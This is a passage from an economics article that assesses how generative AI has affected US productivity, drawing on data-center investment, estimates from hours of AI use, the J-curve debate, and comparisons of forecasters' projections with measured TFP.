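Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains the executives perceived. The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The task formula counts only cost savings, so it would miss many of these gains.

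### Building data centers and using them

Spending on AI raises GDP long before AI makes anyone more productive. Building a data center counts toward GDP immediately, whether or not anyone ever uses the servers. According to The Economist, the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centers and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

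Estimates like this are sensitive to how imports are counted. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $30 million. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) accounts for imports and still finds that software, computers and data centers contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026. The contribution varied widely because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

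Building data centers does little for output per hour, since it adds hours as well as output. Once the servers are running, they raise labor productivity by increasing the capital available per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises only if customers gain more from the computing than it costs to provide. TFP is therefore the better measure of whether people are using AI productively.

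The boost from building also ends sooner than many people expect, because GDP growth depends on the change in investment from one year to the next. BMO reports that the six largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $800 billion this year. If they spent the same amount next year, they would add almost nothing to GDP growth. Continuum Economics' *AI and U.S. Productivity* (2026) expects the construction boom to lift productivity only until 2030 and most of the lasting benefit of using AI to come in the 2030s. It warns that commentators could confuse the two.

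### Estimating the effect from hours of use

Forecasters can also estimate AI's effect without productivity statistics, by multiplying three numbers:

TFP gain over a year = rise in the share of work hours that involve AI × gain in output during those hours × labor share

In February The Economist estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over the previous year. It based this on a rise in the share of work hours spent using AI, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025, and on studies that found gains of 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces. Multiplying the 1.6-point rise by those gains gives 0.24 to 0.48 points, which matches the published range, but this calculation leaves out the labor share. Including the labor share, 52.7 percent in the bureau's latest figures, lowers the result to 0.13 to 0.25 points. The higher range is a reasonable estimate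 for labor productivity after firms have invested in response, but not for TFP.

A forecaster can update the calculation by assuming that hours of AI use grew in line with the number of firms using AI, which rose by 42 percent between November 2025 and October 2026 in the Census survey. The share of hours involving AI would then have risen from 5.7 to about 8.1 percent. That 2.4-point increase implies a TFP gain of about 0.2 to 0.4 points over the year.

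Several assumptions inflate this number. The calculation treats every minute saved as a minute of extra production, but workers may take longer breaks or do less valuable work. If they used only half the saved time productively, the gain would drop to 0.1 to 0.2 points. Workers also spend time correcting poor AI output, sometimes for a colleague who reported saving time. And people may count an hour as involving AI when they asked a chatbot only one question.

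Agents cause an error in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of a four-hour task that an agent completes 60 percent of the time, the employee saves 99 minutes on average. But she reports only her 45 minutes of setup and review as AI use, so applying a gain of 15 to 30 percent to her reported time gives an estimated saving of 7 to 14 minutes. As people move from chat assistants to agents, hours of use will become a worse guide to productivity gains.

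Earlier research from the St. Louis Fed, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024. Dividing this by the 4.1 percent of hours that involved AI gives a gain of 27 percent in those hours, within the range that The Economist used. The two estimates therefore rely on much the same inputs, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

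### The productivity J-curve and its critics

Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" is the later part of the J-curve, after firms have finished reorganizing. The statistics count the hours spent on reorganizing but don't count the result as output. Suppose an economy works 100 hours a year and each hour normally produces one unit of output. For two years, firms spend two of the 100 hours each year on reorganizing, and afterwards every hour produces 3 percent more.

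| Year | Hours of ordinary work | Hours of reorganizing | Measured output | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 98 | −2.0 percent |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 103 | +5.1 percent |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 103 | 0 |

The reorganization produces a one-time productivity gain of 3 percent. Official statistics would show productivity falling, then rising rapidly, then no further change. A forecaster who relied on year 1 would conclude that the technology had failed, and one who extrapolated from year 3 would expect productivity to double in 14 years.

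Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed some direct evidence for the pattern within firms in a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* Manufacturing firms that adopt new technology tend to lose productivity at first, and those that persist see larger gains later. Gains for the whole economy could be smaller, since some firms never recover the cost.

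Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has questioned whether AI will follow a J-curve at all, according to Fortune. A more general objection is that the theory can accommodate almost any data, because its supporters can attribute slow growth to continuing investment and fast growth to the returns on it. *A calm before the AI productivity storm*, by Relihan, describes how Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had already used the theory to suggest that the weak productivity growth since around 2006 was a temporary lull before AI raised productivity.

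The theory can be tested by calculating how much unmeasured spending it requires. In the table, measured growth falls only in year 1, when reorganization begins, and not in year 2, when reorganization continues at the same level. To hide one point of growth every year, unmeasured spending would have to rise each year by 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $300 billion. After three years it would be about $900 billion a year higher, more than the largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. Such an increase is hard to reconcile with surveys in which executives report using AI for an hour and a half a week.

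The fall in adjusted TFP over the past year also fits the bottom of a J-curve better than the later harvest phase, when earlier investments start to raise measured productivity. If Brynjolfsson is right that productivity is following a J-curve, he has probably dated the harvest phase too early.

A statistical model gives some support to the optimists. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster estimate the probability that the economy has entered a period of high growth like the late 1990s. With data to the end of 2025, the probability is 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the model produced a similar split, with the higher probability based on labor productivity, and a boom followed. But an investment surge that led to no boom would also raise labor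 productivity more than TFP, so the resemblance to 1997 is only mildly encouraging.

### How the projections have done so far

The projections from 2023 to 2025 mostly give a total gain over ten years, so what they imply for 2024 to 2026 depends on how that gain is spread over the decade. If AI spreads evenly, a tenth of the gain arrives each year. On the middle adoption curve of Korinek and colleagues, adoption rises from 3 percent at the start of 2024 to 12.5 percent at the end of 2026, and only about 12 percent of the ten-year gain arrives in those three years. The table shows both versions in percentage points of TFP growth a year, with labor productivity projections converted as before.

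| Projection | Even spread | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| McKinsey | 0.07 to 0.4 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Goldman Sachs, if its ten years have begun | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tamkin and McCrory, 2026 only | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| **Measured rise in adjusted TFP growth since 2023** | **0.2** | **0.2** |

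The measured 0.2 points is closest to the OECD's range on the S-curve and to Penn Wharton's even spread, but the data are too noisy for this to be evidence for either. Productivity growth typically varies by about 1.4 points from year to year. If TFP is about as noisy, the average over three and a half years has a standard error of 0.75, so the true change could easily be anywhere from −1.0 to 1.4 points, a range that includes every projection in the table. Acemoglu's projection is 0.6 points a year below Aghion and Bunel's, and it would take about 22 years of data for that gap to reach twice the standard error. Even then, a forecaster would need to know how fast TFP would have grown without AI.

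The ten years in the Goldman Sachs projection begin only when about half of businesses use generative AI, and it isn't clear whether that has happened. Ramp's data suggest that it has, but the Census survey suggests that it hasn't.

A forecaster can check a projection's inputs much sooner. Acemoglu's affected share and adoption share imply that firms would use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's work after ten years, yet 5.7 percent of hours already involved AI by mid-2025. With his figures for the gain per task and the labor share, those hours imply a TFP gain of 0.8 percent, more than the 0.66 percent he projected for the decade. The survey behind the 5.7 percent figure uses a generous measure of hours, so his total could still prove right, but his adoption share looks too low. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues may also have been too cautious. Their median forecast was that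 generative AI would assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, but at the pace assumed above, the share would pass 10 percent in 2027.

Several forecasters have revised their projections or expect to. Anthropic cut its estimate to allow for failed tasks, the OECD's economists raised the top of their range, and CBO expects to raise its forecast early in 2027. Only CBO has cited measured productivity growth as a reason.

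### What to watch

Four indicators should distinguish between the projections sooner than total productivity will. The table compares each indicator's latest reading with what three projections imply. The rows on industries and prices assume that the sectors most exposed to AI (information, finance, and professional and business services) make up a third of output and produce all the gains. The first three rows also assume that the gains arrive evenly.

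| Indicator | Latest reading | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Tamkin and McCrory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra labor productivity growth in exposed sectors, points a year | Large in information, unclear elsewhere | 0.3 | 3 | 5 |
| TFP growth adjusted for utilization, percent a year | 0.7 since 2023, −0.4 in the past year | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Fall in the prices of exposed services relative to others, percent a year | Software prices have risen | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
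| Share of all work done with AI after ten years | 5.7 percent of hours in mid-2025 | 5 percent | 30 percent | 11 percent |

Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found that their productivity trends had stayed fairly consistent over time. A widening gap between high- and low-exposure industries over several years would be a good early sign of AI's effect. Each sector should be compared with its own past growth, because sectors such as information were growing faster long before generative AI. Some of the benefit will also go to customers in other industries, so a small gap would not prove that AI had failed to raise productivity.

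**Adjusted TFP** is the best single number for separating the use of AI from the construction boom. Growth of 1.2 percent or more a year for several years, without another rise in utilization, would be hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's projection. A single year is weak evidence, and heavy spending on reorganization could hold the number down for a while. The bureau's own TFP measure grew by 1.0 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, according to Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running — But It’s Losing Some Steam*.

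If AI makes legal research or bookkeeping cheaper to provide, competition should eventually lower prices. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen instead, possibly because products now include AI features. Price data also affect measured output, because statisticians often estimate a service's output by dividing revenue by a price index. If law firms cut their fees by 10 percent and the price index doesn't reflect the cut, the statistics will show a 10 percent fall in output for the same amount of work.

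Firms could also keep the savings as profit. The share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the year. Both changes are consistent with AI replacing labor, but higher prices for energy and goods could also have raised profits.

**Agent use.** No statistical agency counts the work that agents do. The most useful measure would be the number of hours people would have needed for the tasks that agents completed successfully. It would also distinguish between projections that have similar totals. Aghion and Bunel expect a moderate saving on a large share of work, while Tamkin and McCrory find a very large saving on a small share. AI companies could estimate the measure from their logs, but someone outside the companies would have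 to check which tasks had succeeded.

According to the economics blog Money and Banking, evidence showing which path the economy is on is still years away. The bureau will publish its first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026 on 4 February 2027.
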